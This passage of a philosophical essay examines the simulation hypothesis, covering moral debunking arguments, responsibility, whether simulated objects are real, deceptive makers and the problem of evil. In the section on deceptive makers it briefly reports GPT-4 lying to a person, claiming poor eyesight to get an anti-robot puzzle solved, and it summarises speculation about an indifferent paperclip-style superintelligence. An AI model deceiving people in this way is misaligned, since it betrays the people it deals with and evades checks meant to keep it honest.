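Koon thinks that even the evolutionary version begs the question. Suppose Alex's colleague tells him that she has put a drug in his coffee, and that half the people who take it see geese that aren't there. Alex later sees three geese in a field. He reasons that he can't be hallucinating, because someone who was hallucinating would only imagine seeing geese, and he is actually seeing them. This reasoning plainly fails, because Alex has to judge whether his sight is reliable without relying on the geese. Koon says that realists likewise have to judge whether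 their moral sense is reliable without relying on the beliefs it produces, including the belief that well-being is good.

Koon makes the same point about a whole society in another story. Explorers in 2988 find a planet whose people resemble us but never enter certain areas. When asked why, they say the areas are obviously forbidden. The explorers work out that these areas once contained radioactive thorium, which damaged eggs and sperm, and that natural selection gave the inhabitants a sense of duty to stay away. The thorium has since decayed into lead. Koon thinks that once the inhabitants hear this, they are no longer justified in believing that the areas are forbidden.

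One of their philosophers could offer a third-factor explanation. She might say that evolution led her people to avoid the forbidden areas, and that those areas really are forbidden, so evolution led them to the truth. We wouldn't find this convincing, and realists have to explain why the same argument is better when we make it about well-being.

They could reply that Koon asks them to give up too much. Alex can stop trusting his eyes about geese and still know what geese are and how drugs work. But someone who sets aside every moral belief has no basis left for working out what morality would be like, and the philosopher Katia Vavova argues that she then couldn't know that her moral beliefs were likely to be mistaken. Koon answers with the example of Pete, who knew nothing about morphic resonance and still had good reason to stop trusting his box. Sinclair (2018), in *Belief pills and the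 possibility of moral epistemology*, suggests that we can reasonably assume something about moral truth here, unless debunkers can show otherwise without making their own argument unnecessary.

But Pete had very little reason to trust the box to begin with, and he could give up his belief without giving up anything else. Koon admits that the ban on using our moral beliefs is the least secure part of the argument. On a rival view, people should weigh all their evidence together, including how obvious it seems that torturing children is wrong. Doubts about our moral sense would then count against that belief without always defeating it. Someone who takes this view could keep that belief after learning that makers had shaped her values, and give up less obvious moral beliefs.

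Some realists deny that moral knowledge depends on feelings or hunches. Bogardus (2016) argues in *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument* that evolution threatens only beliefs that rest on such mental states, as when disgust leads someone to think that incest is wrong. If people can sometimes just see that rape is wrong, as they might see that a proof is valid, evolution could have shaped their disgust without affecting this insight. Bogardus thinks such an ability would be hard to fit into a purely natural world. Makers raise a different problem, because they might have given us a feeling of insight without any real insight. People with only that feeling would be as confident as people who really knew moral truths.

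### Doubting the doubt

Debunking arguments rely on rules about what people should believe, such as not trusting a source they have reason to think is unreliable. Evolution presumably shaped our sense of these rules too. Critics conclude that if an evolutionary origin discredits our moral beliefs, it also discredits these rules, and therefore the debunking arguments that rely on them.

Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, replies that scientists know far less about how our sense of evidence evolved than about how morality did. That reply wouldn't help with makers, since anyone able to rewrite our moral beliefs could presumably rewrite our standards of evidence as well. (They could tamper with our beliefs about the physical world too, which raises further problems.)

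A better reply uses an imaginary drug called Stopsucarin, which distorts people's thinking about both what they should do and what they should believe. Eric has reached some conclusions about difficult moral questions when he learns that he has taken it. He decides to drop those conclusions, but he made that decision with the drug in his system, so he can't trust it either. According to the critics' reasoning, his moral conclusions should now be safe again, which is absurd. Doubting his decision to drop them gives him no reason to trust them, so he should suspend judgement about all of it.

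Koon is right that an argument can take away our confidence without leaving us confident in the argument. But such an argument leaves Eric with nothing definite to believe, not even that he ought to suspend judgement. Eric can wait for the drug to wear off and then think again, but people whose makers had shaped all their thinking about right, wrong and evidence could not. Koon adds that constructivists about evidence as well as morality don't have this problem, because for them the rules of good reasoning also come from human minds and practices.

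### Whether designed people would deserve blame

Even if makers had shaped our values, we might still be responsible for what we did. In *Simulation & Manipulation*, Wen (2025) argues that if we are in a simulation, our makers are manipulating us, but we are morally responsible anyway.

Many philosophers think it does. Derk Pereboom imagines neuroscientists who send signals to a man's brain so that he decides to commit a murder. Most people feel that the man isn't to blame. Pereboom argues that the man is no different, in any way that matters for blame, from an ordinary person in a world where the past and the laws of nature settle everything people do. Wen agrees that there is no difference, but concludes that both are responsible.

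Wen doesn't need the premise that we are simulated. It would be enough if there could be simulated people who were both manipulated and responsible. So the argument doesn't depend on whether Bostrom is right, but it does depend on the other two premises.

Wen argues that simulation is a kind of manipulation because both work the same way. One party sets things up, fixed rules take over, and another party's action is then certain to follow. But if a simulation included random events, the action wouldn't be certain. And makers who only picked some physical laws wouldn't have wanted anybody to do anything in particular. Wen replies that the manipulator's exact intentions don't matter, and cites Alfred Mele's story of a goddess who designs a fertilised egg. But Mele's goddess chooses her design to bring about a particular event thirty years later. Parents also start a process that leads to everything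 their child does, and nobody calls that manipulation. The premise that simulation is manipulation looks true if our makers planned our actions, but doubtful if they didn't.

Wen gives two reasons to think that simulated people would be responsible. One is that their makers would want them to be. People who can take credit for their achievements find their lives more meaningful and work harder, which helps the makers get what they want. For example, a scientist looking for a cure for cancer would work harder if she could take credit for her work. But she would work just as hard if she wrongly believed that she deserved the credit, so makers who cared only about her work could give her that belief without making her responsible.

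The other reason is that a simulation can contain what we usually look for when we hold people responsible, namely people who act and others who resent or thank them. According to Wen, this makes it likely that simulated people are responsible if ordinary people are. However, the man in Pereboom's story also lives among people who resent him. If the neuroscientists' signals excuse him, their resentment doesn't change that. So these conditions can't show that manipulated people are responsible, and Wen admits that they are only strong signs of responsibility.

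Wen's conclusion seems more plausible for some simulated people than for others. Suppose a woman steals her friend's savings, and both then learn that they live in a simulation. If the makers chose only the laws of physics, the friend would have little reason to stop being angry, because the woman still knew what she was doing and could have been persuaded not to do it. If the makers wanted this theft and gave her the desire for it that morning, the friend might reasonably blame them instead.

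Makers could also reduce people's responsibility by damaging their moral judgement. We usually blame people less for a wrong that they couldn't have recognised as wrong. Suppose makers built a man who saw nothing wrong in hurting strangers, and no argument or plea could change his mind. He might be in full control of his actions and know how much pain he was causing, so his neighbours would have good reason to lock him up. But it would be hard to say that he should have known it was wrong.

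## Whether it would discredit our beliefs about the world

Makers who could choose people's moral beliefs could presumably choose their beliefs about the world as well. Chalmers thinks it is a mistake to conclude from the simulation hypothesis, as many people do, that nothing around them is real and that most of their beliefs about tables, trees and their own hands are therefore false.

### Tables made of bits

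Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, divides the simulation hypothesis into parts and asks whether each part would make ordinary beliefs false. One part is that computation underlies physics. Beneath electrons and quarks there would be bits, and beneath the bits, whatever machinery runs them. If physicists discovered this, they would say that chairs consist of something unexpected, as people did when they learned about atoms, rather than that chairs don't exist. Another part is that beings outside our space and time created the world. Many religious people already believe something like this without doubting that ordinary objects exist.

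For people like Neo, whose brains are outside the simulation, Chalmers adds that the mind lies outside the physical world and interacts with it, which is roughly what Descartes thought. This part doesn't apply to a simulated person, because her mind runs inside the simulation. The other two parts fully describe her situation, and neither implies that chairs don't exist.

Chalmers would say that whether a simulated table is a table depends on who is speaking. If we simulate a town, its storms don't make us wet, and one might object that its tables therefore aren't tables. But when the townspeople say "rain", they mean the thing that has always fallen on them, and it does make them wet. Similarly, in The Matrix, Neo's body in the pod is bald, but what he has always called "hair" is something in the simulation, and he does have that. Chalmers also says the child in the film is wrong to tell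 Neo that there is no spoon.

This answer assumes that it doesn't matter what runs the computation or why anyone built it. A critic could object that a cup has to fill a region of space, while the makers' computer might store the data for the cup and its saucer in different buildings. Chalmers points out that nobody can pick out the exact part of the quantum wavefunction (physicists' basic description of matter) that is a particular chair either, yet we still believe the chair exists.

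He seems to be right about the beliefs people rely on. A woman who puts her cup on a table believes that the table will hold it, that her husband can see it too, and that it will still be there after lunch. All of this would be true in a good simulation. She might also believe that the table has nothing to do with computation, and she would be wrong, but correcting that belief wouldn't require her to use the table any differently.

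### Simulations that leave things out

This defence works best if the makers simulate a whole universe in full detail from the Big Bang onwards. Chalmers accepts that less complete simulations would make some of our beliefs false. If the makers started the program last year, with fossils and memories already in place, people would be right that there are tables but wrong that they had childhoods. If they simulated only one region, its people would be right about their own street but wrong about distant countries. If they simulated only things large enough to see, there would be no electrons. And if they gave minds to only some of the population, a man could be right that his wife was in the kitchen but wrong that she was enjoying the music.

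Someone who entered a simulation recently would be wrong about her current surroundings but right about her earlier life, the opposite of someone whose world began recently. Chalmers imagines that somebody put him into a simulation yesterday, and that he now seems to be gambling in Las Vegas while he is really in a laboratory in Tucson. He is wrong about where he is, because by "Las Vegas" he still means the city in the world where he grew up, but he is right that he was born in Sydney. Makers could mislead a simulated person in the same way by moving her from one simulated world to another.

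Chalmers thinks the hero of *The Truman Show* is worse off than Neo, though most people think the reverse. Truman lives among actors on a huge television set, so his street is real, but he is badly mistaken about his friends and about everything beyond the set. Chalmers finds only one case that would discredit nearly all our beliefs about the world, in which our experiences have no cause and fit together by an enormous coincidence.

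The simulations that would make most of our beliefs true also take the most resources to run. Bostrom thinks that even if makers could simulate a universe in full detail, we probably wouldn't be in such a simulation, because they could run a far larger number of simplified ones with the same resources. So the same reasoning about numbers that suggests we are simulated also suggests that our makers simplified our world.

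In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers gives an example of a shortcut. A bowl of ice melts while nobody is watching, and the makers of the simulation calculate only the water's temperature a day later. We would believe that the ice had melted gradually, but no gradual melting would have happened in the simulation. A hurricane would be riskier to simplify, because people could later study the traces it left. So we should expect makers who wanted to save money to leave out mainly what nobody would check.

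### How small a simulation might be

Schwitzgebel (2014), in *1% Skepticism*, agrees that people in a large, stable simulation would be right about most things. He worries about simulations that are small or brief, or whose laws are about to change. Their makers might find it easy to copy and splice people from a template and run them for a short time as experiments or toys, much as SimCity comes with ready-made cities. He puts the chance that he is in such a simulation at about 0.1%, give or take a factor of ten. He gives similar chances to dreaming and to being badly wrong about his place in the universe, for instance because he is a Boltzmann brain. Overall, he is about 99% confident that no radically sceptical possibility is true.

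In a later exchange, Schwitzgebel asks whether the makers might have simulated a single city. Anyone who left would disappear, then come back with false memories of having been elsewhere. Chalmers doubts that this would be much less work for the makers. He imagines being in New York and remembering a long video call with Schwitzgebel in California. The makers would need a nearly complete simulation of Schwitzgebel to produce his half of the conversation. They would need the same for everyone else New Yorkers talk to, and soon they would be simulating most of the planet.

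Schwitzgebel replies that the simulation needn't be perfect, because the makers could correct inconsistencies afterwards and rewrite people's memories. Chalmers calls this mind control and treats it as a separate problem, since somebody could tamper with a mind without simulating its world. That's true, but it seems fair to treat memory editing as part of the simulation problem, because a simulated person's memories are stored on the makers' computer and Bostrom lists memory editing among the ordinary ways to hide a mistake.

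Chalmers has a better argument about numbers. If the makers ran a million simulations of one person in a room for every simulation of a planet with a billion people, the planets would still hold a thousand times as many people as the rooms. The rooms would hold more people only if there were more than a billion rooms for each planet. Counting moments of experience rather than people would widen the gap, because a life of 80 years contains more than eight million five-minute stretches.

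Schwitzgebel accepts that this matters but thinks the difference in resources needed could be enormous. We run many small simulations as games and research projects, while our simulations of the whole planet, such as climate models, don't include individual people. He adds that if we have no idea what the makers would want or what resources anything would take, we can't be confident that our simulation is large. That seems right, though it also gives us no reason to be confident that our simulation is small.

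The two philosophers disagree less about the practical consequences than they appear to. Schwitzgebel now gives the simulation hypothesis a probability of between 0.1% and 1%, and notes that Chalmers gives it at least 25% or so. Chalmers also allows at least a one in ten chance that a simulation would be small, so he should think there is at least a 2.5% chance that he is in a small simulation. Schwitzgebel's figure would be below 1% even if he thought nine simulations in ten were small. Chalmers therefore has more reason than Schwitzgebel to doubt our ordinary beliefs, although he is the one defending them.

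### Whether the simulation argument undermines itself

Bostrom bases his estimates of computing power on the physics of our world. If we are in a simulation, that physics may be true only inside it. Several critics have said that his argument therefore undermines itself.

In *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism* (2013), Jonathan Birch argues that Bostrom has to trust our evidence about the physical limits of computers while distrusting our evidence about what we are made of. But surgeons have looked inside many skulls and found brains made of living cells. If we can take evidence at face value, we seem to know that we aren't programs, and if we can't, we have no reliable estimates about computers either. Birch grants that it could sometimes be reasonable to trust one sort of evidence and doubt the other, but he thinks we are not in such a situation.

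Selective doubt is reasonable in some cases. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers imagines knowing that nine in ten zoo "zebras" are holograms that look exactly like zebras. A visitor who sees one should be 90% confident that it is a hologram, even if it happens to be real. Suppose she learned about the holograms from a newspaper. She is trusting the newspaper and doubting her eyes, but she has a reason to doubt that the zebras are real and no reason to doubt newspapers. If the newspaper had reported that nine in ten newspapers were forgeries, she would have had to doubt the report too.

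Bostrom's argument could resemble either newspaper story, depending on who the makers are. If they were simulating their own past, they would presumably copy their own physics, so our estimates would be roughly right about their computers. If they invented our world, they might have given it any physics, and we could learn almost nothing about their computers from our estimates.

Bostrom replies that one of his three alternatives is true whether or not we are simulated. If we are not, our evidence about computers is as good as it looks, and his argument holds. If we are, we don't need any estimates to know that somebody can run simulations.

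This reply depends on how Bostrom states the third alternative. The FAQ says that we are almost certainly simulated. The version used earlier says that almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated, which could be false even if we are simulated. Suppose a world of 100 billion real people contains one computer, which simulates a village of 500 and is then switched off. The villagers are simulated, but almost everyone is real. So Bostrom should say that either one of the three alternatives is true or we are simulated anyway. This change makes little difference to someone who hoped to show that we are real.

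Chalmers offers a bolder reply in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*. He argues that if our evidence about computers is badly misleading, the most likely explanation is that we are simulated, and if it isn't, the original argument shows that we probably are. The first half is doubtful, because physicists could simply be wrong about what a planet-sized computer could do. Chalmers himself says that excessive computing requirements should stay on the list of reasons why there might be few simulations. He also admits that, since many simulations would be misleading, the argument can easily be turned into one for doubting some of our scientific knowledge.

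Boltzmann brains raise a similar problem. Chalmers follows the physicist Sean Carroll here, who calls theories that imply we are probably such brains cognitively unstable, because we couldn't be justified in believing them if they were true.

Godfrey-Smith (2023) discusses Boltzmann brains together with memory and reasoning that takes time. Following a long argument requires remembering how it began. In a passage Chalmers quotes, Godfrey-Smith says that seriously suspecting you are in a simulation means suspecting that your memories "might be cooked up". Chalmers disagrees. A Boltzmann brain that remembers a physics lecture never attended one, but in a long-running simulation the lecture took place and the lecturer described particles that really existed.

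Each of them is right about some simulations. We can trust our memories enough to follow Bostrom's argument if our world has been running for billions of years, but not if it started five minutes ago. So nobody could use physics and history to show that we are probably in a five-minute simulation or, for the same reason, that we are probably Boltzmann brains. Someone who gave the five-minute simulation a one-in-a-thousand chance before hearing the argument should return to that estimate afterwards.

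The objection therefore weakens the case for strange makers and short-lived simulated worlds much more than the case for makers who are simulating their own past. It also can't make anyone certain again that she is real, because if she doubts the estimates on the grounds that she might be simulated, she already accepts that she might be.

### Makers who might want to deceive us

Some makers might deceive their simulated people on purpose, rather than just leave out Peru to save money. In *Illusory world skepticism*, Schneider imagines a superintelligent AI called Pandora, who wants her simulated people to be as wrong as possible about her own world. She gives their world different laws from her own, a fake history and an invented religion, and fills their internet with AI systems that spread false information.

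Schneider accepts that tables in Pandora's world would be real. She thinks that if we are simulated, the maker is probably a superintelligent AI, because the most advanced civilisations in the universe have probably been replaced by their machines or merged with them. She also thinks such a machine might well be deceptive, since AI systems already are. In one early test, GPT-4 needed a person to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots, and told him it was a human with poor eyesight. She says the chance that we live in a deliberate illusion may be below 10% but is too high to dismiss.

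Chalmers answers that someone can want to deceive people and fail. The machines in *The Matrix* may have meant to give people the illusion of tables, but the tables they made were real. Laws of nature that differ from Pandora's own are still the true laws of the world she made. The fake history would still be a deception, and Chalmers accepts that makers could deceive us about many particular matters. He also doubts that an AI able to simulate a universe would have the faults of existing systems.

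Schneider and Chalmers are both guessing what the makers would be like, Schneider from the faults of today's machines and Chalmers from the hope that better machines would have fewer. If humans can't judge a superintelligence's values, neither guess is worth much, and we couldn't say whether such makers would be likely to deceive us.

Philosophers of religion have already argued about this. Erik Wielenberg's *Sceptical Theism and Divine Lies* (2010) argues that if God may have good reasons we can't see for allowing terrible suffering, as skeptical theists claim, God may also have such reasons for lying to us. Good people sometimes lie, for example to hide a refugee from soldiers, and a far wiser being might know of many more good reasons to lie. Wielenberg concludes that a skeptical theist can't know something, such as that there is life after death, solely on God's word, though he doesn't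 claim that God probably lies.

The same would be true of messages from makers. Bostrom imagines a window popping up in front of someone, with text saying she is in a computer simulation. She could reasonably believe this, because it would explain the window. But suppose a second message said that her dead brother was living happily in another simulation. How much she should believe this depends on how likely the makers are to be sincere, as with the adviser who wanted to run the courts. If she can't understand their reasons, she can't estimate that likelihood.

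*The Pandora's Box Objection to Skeptical Theism* (Stephen Law, 2015) extends the argument from what God says to what we see. In Law's story, a man called Olly has a reality projector, which produces completely convincing illusions of solid objects. Suppose you see an orange on a table, and then learn that Olly has his projector with him and that you have no idea how likely he is to be using it. It seems you should no longer be sure there is an orange. Law argues that skeptical theists are in this position about everything they see, because they have no idea how likely it is that God has a good reason to show them illusions.

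Bergmann replies on the skeptical theists' behalf that we know by common sense that the world around us is not an illusion, so we can infer that God, if there is one, had no good enough reason to make it one. But you couldn't look at the orange and infer that Olly had left his projector off, just as Alex, who knew about the drug in his coffee, couldn't infer from seeing geese that he wasn't hallucinating.

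The philosopher Francis Jonbäck replies that skeptical theists can limit their skepticism to God's reasons without doubting everything else. For this to work, they need a reason for drawing the line there beyond wanting to keep their ordinary beliefs.

If we are simulated, not knowing our makers' motives gives us much more reason to doubt what we can't check than what we use every day. Chalmers's argument about tables supports this. To keep us believing in a table, the makers have to produce something that looks solid from every side, holds cups and hurts when we walk into it, and anything that does all this is a table, whatever their motives were. But they can make us believe in dinosaurs by producing only bones, without ever making a dinosaur. This distinction would fail if the makers tampered with our reasoning, because we might then be wrong about whether we had checked anything.

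### Having no idea how likely deception is

Suppose a woman who remembers her grandmother thinks there is a 20% chance that she is simulated. If she also thought that 90% of simulations contained false memories of grandmothers, there would be an 18% chance that she was in one of those simulations. If she has no idea how often the makers of simulations do this, the chance that they have deceived her could be anything from 0% to 20%, because they can't have deceived her unless she is simulated. Even without putting a probability on their motives, she can be at least 80% confident that she had the grandmother she remembers, apart from ordinary doubts about her memory.

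For someone certain that she was simulated, the range would run from 0% to 100%, so she couldn't say how likely her memory was to be true. A believer who is certain that God exists but refuses to estimate how likely God is to deceive us has the same problem. Wielenberg's and Law's arguments are therefore much more serious for such a believer than for someone who merely suspects that there are makers.

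It is harder to say whether a belief should be shaken just because you can't assign a probability to a possibility that would undermine it. If it always should, nobody could believe anything. For example, you can't say how likely it is that an invisible prankster has replaced your keys with perfect copies, but you needn't doubt that the keys you are holding are yours. A rule requiring that doubt would also undermine itself, because you can't say how likely it is that the prankster has misled you about what people ought to believe.

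You have better reason to worry about Olly than about the prankster, because you know that Olly exists and has his projector with him. You trust your eyes because thousands of oranges you saw turned out to be edible, but those oranges were in rooms without projectors, so they give you little reason to trust your eyes in this one.

Learning that you were simulated would be different from learning that you had moved from a safe room to a dangerous one, because the makers, if they exist, were already there for every orange you ever ate. Whatever they wanted, things that looked like oranges kept tasting like oranges, and that is still a reason to expect the next one to. The makers might change their minds, so this record is a better guide to this afternoon than to the next century. You have no similar record for beliefs about your grandmother's life or dinosaurs, because you have never gone back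 to the distant past to check them.

The record is itself a set of memories, which the makers could have invented this morning, and no further memory could rule that out. But a sceptic who objects on this ground is asking us to defend all our beliefs at once without using any of them, which we couldn't do even if there were no makers.

### Minds that nobody designed

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga thinks that people who believe in evolution but not in God already face this problem. He argued in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993) that natural selection acts on what creatures do, and on what they believe only if it affects what they do. He imagines a prehistoric man called Paul who would love to be eaten by a tiger. Whenever Paul sees one, he decides that it is unlikely to eat him and runs off to look for one that is more likely to. Paul survives, even though his beliefs about tigers are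 false.

Plantinga concludes that if nobody guided evolution, the probability that our minds are reliable is either low or impossible to assign. Either way, he says, someone who accepts this should doubt everything she believes, including that there is no God. So he thinks atheism combined with evolution undermines itself.

Plantinga argues that being unable to say how likely a source is to be right is enough reason to stop believing it. He describes an explorer who lands on a distant planet and finds something like a radio, which produces English sentences about matters he knows nothing about, such as the weather in Beijing. At first he believes them. Then he realises that he has no idea who made the device or what it is for, so he can't say how likely it is to be right and should stop believing it. But the explorer has never checked any of its sentences, so he had no good reason to trust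 it in the first place, just as Pete had no good reason to trust his clicking box. If the device had correctly forecast the next day's weather outside his ship for 300 days, he could reasonably trust its forecast for tomorrow without knowing who had built it.

Paul is also less typical than Plantinga needs him to be. His odd desire and his false belief cancel out when he meets a tiger, but he also has to deal with rivers, cliffs, poisonous berries and his neighbours. If his mistakes had a one in five chance of cancelling out in each of ten such situations, he would get through all ten about once in ten million tries. Someone with ordinary desires and roughly true beliefs would do much better.

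Plantinga's other suggestion is harder to answer. A tribe might think that everything is a witch, and believe that one witch is good to eat and another is about to fall on them. Since there are no witches, all these beliefs might count as false, but the tribe would cope very well. Chalmers's argument about tables suggests that the tribe is wrong about what trees ultimately are but right about where they are, how tall they are and which ones have fruit. Simulated people who had never considered that their world might be made of bits would be in much the same position.

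The argument about Paul also works for designed minds, if their makers want them to feed themselves and stay alive for a long time. Makers who want this have a good reason to give those minds true beliefs about food and cliffs, even if the makers don't care about truth. That reason doesn't extend to beliefs about the origin of the universe or about the makers themselves.

Plantinga escapes his own argument because he believes God made humans to know the truth. Someone who also believes God's reasons are beyond us can't say how likely God was to do that. She might have to doubt her own mind for the same reason Plantinga thinks an atheist should, unless she can claim to know something about what God wants.

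## What the world could tell us about its makers' values

People who don't know what their makers want can't tell how far to trust them. If the makers never explain themselves, people could still look at the world, including its great deal of suffering, and ask who would have built it this way.

### Suffering as evidence that nobody made us

Facal (2024) argues in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis* that this suffering makes it less likely that we are simulated. Rowe asked why a good God would permit it, and Facal asks the same about the makers of a simulation. They would have almost unlimited power over the program and could find out almost anything that happened in it. So if they let children die of cancer, they must not care enough to prevent it, and Facal thinks makers that callous are unlikely.

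Facal argues that nobody could build such a simulation without a long history of working together. Creatures that work together have to treat one another decently, and over time they extend this treatment to outsiders. In the last 300 years or so, humans abolished slavery, gave women the vote and began to protect animals. A more advanced civilisation would have had longer to continue in this direction, so he expects it to care about simulated people too.

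Facal says he can't put a number on how much this lowers the probability that we are simulated, but invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose a woman starts out 50% confident that we are simulated. She thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a simulated world would contain as much suffering as ours, and a 0.8 chance that a world nobody made would. Her confidence that we are simulated should then be

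(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2

If she had started out 90% confident, she would drop only to about 69%.

If she got her 50% from Bostrom's argument, she has already taken the suffering into account and shouldn't lower her confidence for it again, because he compares simulated and real people who have experiences like ours, including toothache and grief. Facal's argument would instead give her a reason to think that few civilisations run such simulations, which is Bostrom's second alternative. In the earlier example with 10,000 civilisations, about 99% of histories were simulated. If kindness led civilisations to run a tenth as many simulations, the share would still be 91%. It would fall to 9% if they ran a thousandth as many.

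Kindness might not cut the number that far, because one cruel individual could make up for many kind ones. Facal replies that a single person would probably lack the resources to simulate a universe. But on the figures given earlier, a planet-sized computer could run more than 60,000 human histories a second, counting only the computation needed for the minds. If a billion people shared it equally, each could run a human history in under five hours.

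Kind makers might also have a good reason to let people suffer, such as learning from our world how to prevent a pandemic in theirs. Facal answers that they could have used beings that don't feel anything. That may not be possible, because the simulation argument assumes that a detailed enough copy of a human brain would have human experiences. Makers who needed accurate copies of humans might therefore have to accept that those copies would suffer.

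Facal replies more generally that each of these stories adds a detail to the simulation hypothesis, and added details make a hypothesis less likely. That is true of each story, but the chances of different stories add up. Suppose we are simulated, and there is a 0.05 chance that a cruel individual made us, a 0.05 chance that kind makers needed the knowledge, and a 0.1 chance that the makers left the program running unattended. If all three would lead to a world like ours, the chance of such a world is already 0.2, and more stories of this kind would raise it.

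Human history also supports Facal less than he thinks. Slaves and women lived among the people who came to recognise their rights, and many fought for those rights themselves. Simulated people can't pressure their makers with strikes or marches. They are more like laboratory mice, which humans protect by law but still use in painful experiments. And if the maker was a superintelligent AI, it might never have had to cooperate with equals.

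### If the makers' reasons are beyond us

The figure of 0.2 is a guess about what makers would want. Someone who thinks the makers' reasons are beyond human understanding can't accept it, for the same reason a skeptical theist won't conclude that God had no reason to let the fawn burn.

If she refuses to put any number in its place, the chance that makers would produce a world like ours could be anything from 0% to 100%. Her confidence that we are simulated, starting from 50%, could end up anywhere from 0% to about 56%. Staying at 50% would mean thinking that makers are exactly as likely as unguided nature to produce this much suffering, and she has no basis for that either. She also couldn't treat a happier world as evidence of kind makers.

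People's disapproval of suffering may be a better clue to the makers' values than the suffering itself. Makers who wanted their creatures to approve of them could have built people who saw nothing wrong with childhood cancer. Most people think it is terrible, so the makers, if there are any, either didn't control human moral beliefs in that much detail, had some reason to let people condemn their work, or didn't care what people thought of them.

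### Makers who would leave the suffering in

Kind makers might think they owe us less than Facal supposes. The blogger Philosophy Bear imagines a simulated person who accuses her maker of mistreating her. The maker asks whether she would rather never have existed, and she says no. The maker then explains that the simulation was built to find something out, that constant bliss would interfere with this, and that funding would stop if the money were spent on making people happy. The maker argues that nobody has been wronged, because everyone in the simulation has a life with more good than bad.

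Our world may not meet even this low standard. Some babies live for a week in pain and then die. The maker could say that such babies have no experiences, or that they go on to a better life, but we could not check either claim. The standard also seems too low. Parents who give a child a life worth living still wrong her if they beat her, even if she is glad they had her.

Philosophy Bear also suggests that the makers might be more generous. They might want to create as many different happy people as possible, and have turned to lives like ours after running out of blissful ones to simulate. Or they might want to bring back everyone who ever died. They would have only partial records of the dead, so to get each person roughly right, they would have to run many versions of history, including the miserable parts that made people who they were. In both scenarios, the makers would move people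 somewhere better when they died.

Schwitzgebel's makers are much less admirable. In a Slate essay reprinted on the Blog of the APA, he imagines a sadistic adolescent who might surprise us with a plague of Godzillas, or spill a drink on his computer and destroy us all. Such a maker needn't have any reason for the suffering. He might enjoy it, or might never have considered whether the people in his game could feel.

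Other makers might understand that we suffer but want the data anyway. *Our Reality*, a post on an internet forum, proposes that a superintelligence with a goal like the paperclip machine's is simulating us. It expects to meet other superintelligences that want the same resources as it spreads through space. It therefore simulates many species like ours to see what kinds of AI they build, which helps it decide how much of its resources to devote to weapons and what trades it might make. Our suffering makes no difference to its goal, so the superintelligence does nothing to prevent it.

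The post offers the same explanation for much besides suffering, including why we live just before a superintelligence might arrive and why we have met no aliens. It also argues that nobody made our world for fun, because history has no satisfying plot and most of us aren't playing exciting roles. It points out that people who play historical games usually choose to be kings rather than peasants.

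Some of this evidence is very weak. The post counts the complexity of our world in favour of the hypothesis, because an accurate simulation would need it, but also counts the simplicity of our physics, because simple laws take little computation to run. It acknowledges that the second point counts against the first. One commenter objects that engineers simulate cars without simulating every molecule, so a machine that wanted only to predict our AI could probably use much simpler simulations, perhaps with nobody conscious in them. Another points out that a superintelligence with good values would also want to know about its rivals, so even if we knew that the makers wanted this information, we wouldn't know whether they were indifferent to us.

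### Blaming the makers instead of God

Some philosophers have used the simulation hypothesis to defend belief in God. *The Omission Theodicy* (2025) places their proposals among "subsumption theodicies", which explain apparently natural evils, such as earthquakes and disease, as results of what free creatures did or failed to do. In older versions, the culprits are the first humans or fallen angels. Barry Dainton and Dustin Crummett suggest that they could instead be the makers of our simulation.

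Dainton (2018), in *Natural evil*, compares our world to the Grand Theft Auto video games. Those games contain so much violence because their designers put it there, and he thinks our diseases could have the same explanation. God would have created our world's makers and let them choose freely, just as believers often say God lets humans choose whether to commit murder.

Crummett argues that this avoids some problems with the older versions. Animals suffered for hundreds of millions of years before humans existed to sin. And if angels and demons had fought over the laws of nature, it would be surprising if the resulting laws were so precisely balanced that life could exist. Neither problem arises if the makers chose the laws themselves.

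Dainton thinks that someone who is sure God exists, and has no better explanation of natural evil, should be almost certain that we are simulated. Suppose a believer starts out 10% confident that we are simulated. Like the woman in the earlier example, she gives a 0.2 chance that makers would produce this much suffering, but only a 0.01 chance that a good God would do so directly. Her confidence should rise to about 69%. Facal draws the opposite conclusion from the same evidence because he compares makers with unguided nature, while the believer compares them with a perfectly good God.

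This solution fits badly with ancestor-simulations, the kind of simulation Bostrom's argument best supports. If the makers copied their own past, their ancestors had cholera too, and we would still have to explain why God allowed it. Dainton accepts that a world God made directly would have to contain far less natural evil than ours. On his account, then, the makers must have added most of the natural evil in ours, perhaps for research, amusement or art, and God must have let them. Many people who think God should stop a murderer will think it even more important to stop someone from giving cancer to millions of children.

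### Living for an audience

In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) advises people who think they might be simulated to, all else equal, care less about other people, live more for today, try to take part in important events, be more entertaining, and keep the famous people around them happy.

Two of these suggestions depend less on what the makers enjoy. If the simulation may stop soon, saving for old age is less worthwhile, and if some of the people around you have no experiences, helping them may do no good. But neither possibility should change anyone's life much. Suppose a man thinks there is a 20% chance he is simulated, and that half the people in simulations feel nothing. He should then think there is only a 10% chance that his neighbour feels nothing, so he still has nearly all his usual reason to drive her to hospital.

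Hanson's advice to be entertaining depends on the makers' purpose. In a passage quoted in *We are living in a material world* (Robert H., 2015), he says that you should want to be entertaining if our descendants like entertaining simulations. He adds that tastes vary between times and cultures. He also suggests trying to keep an especially interesting event from ending, since the simulation might end soon afterwards.

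Other purposes would call for different behaviour. If the makers were studying ordinary life in the 21st century, a man who juggled at funerals to please them might spoil their results. If they were Philosophy Bear's rescuers, he would not need to impress them, because they planned to save him anyway. If *Our Reality* is right, the program will stop once humans either lose control to a superintelligence or make sure they never build one. In that case, anyone who wanted the world to last would try to delay both outcomes. A commenter suggests pausing AI development for a while so that the makers have to wait.

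Hanson later doubted that he was simulated. In an interview with Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he says that people today spend very little time simulating typical farmers or hunter-gatherers, so people in the future probably won't be very interested in us. This is also a guess about the makers' tastes based on our own.

Even if people knew what would please their makers, they might not have a moral reason to do it. In *Are you praying to a videogame God?*, Drob (2023) argues that power over us wouldn't make a maker worthy of worship, since a maker with unlimited power could still be unethical or sadistic. Praying to such a maker would be like petitioning a powerful king. It might work, and people in danger might be wise to try it, but they would first need some idea of what the maker liked.

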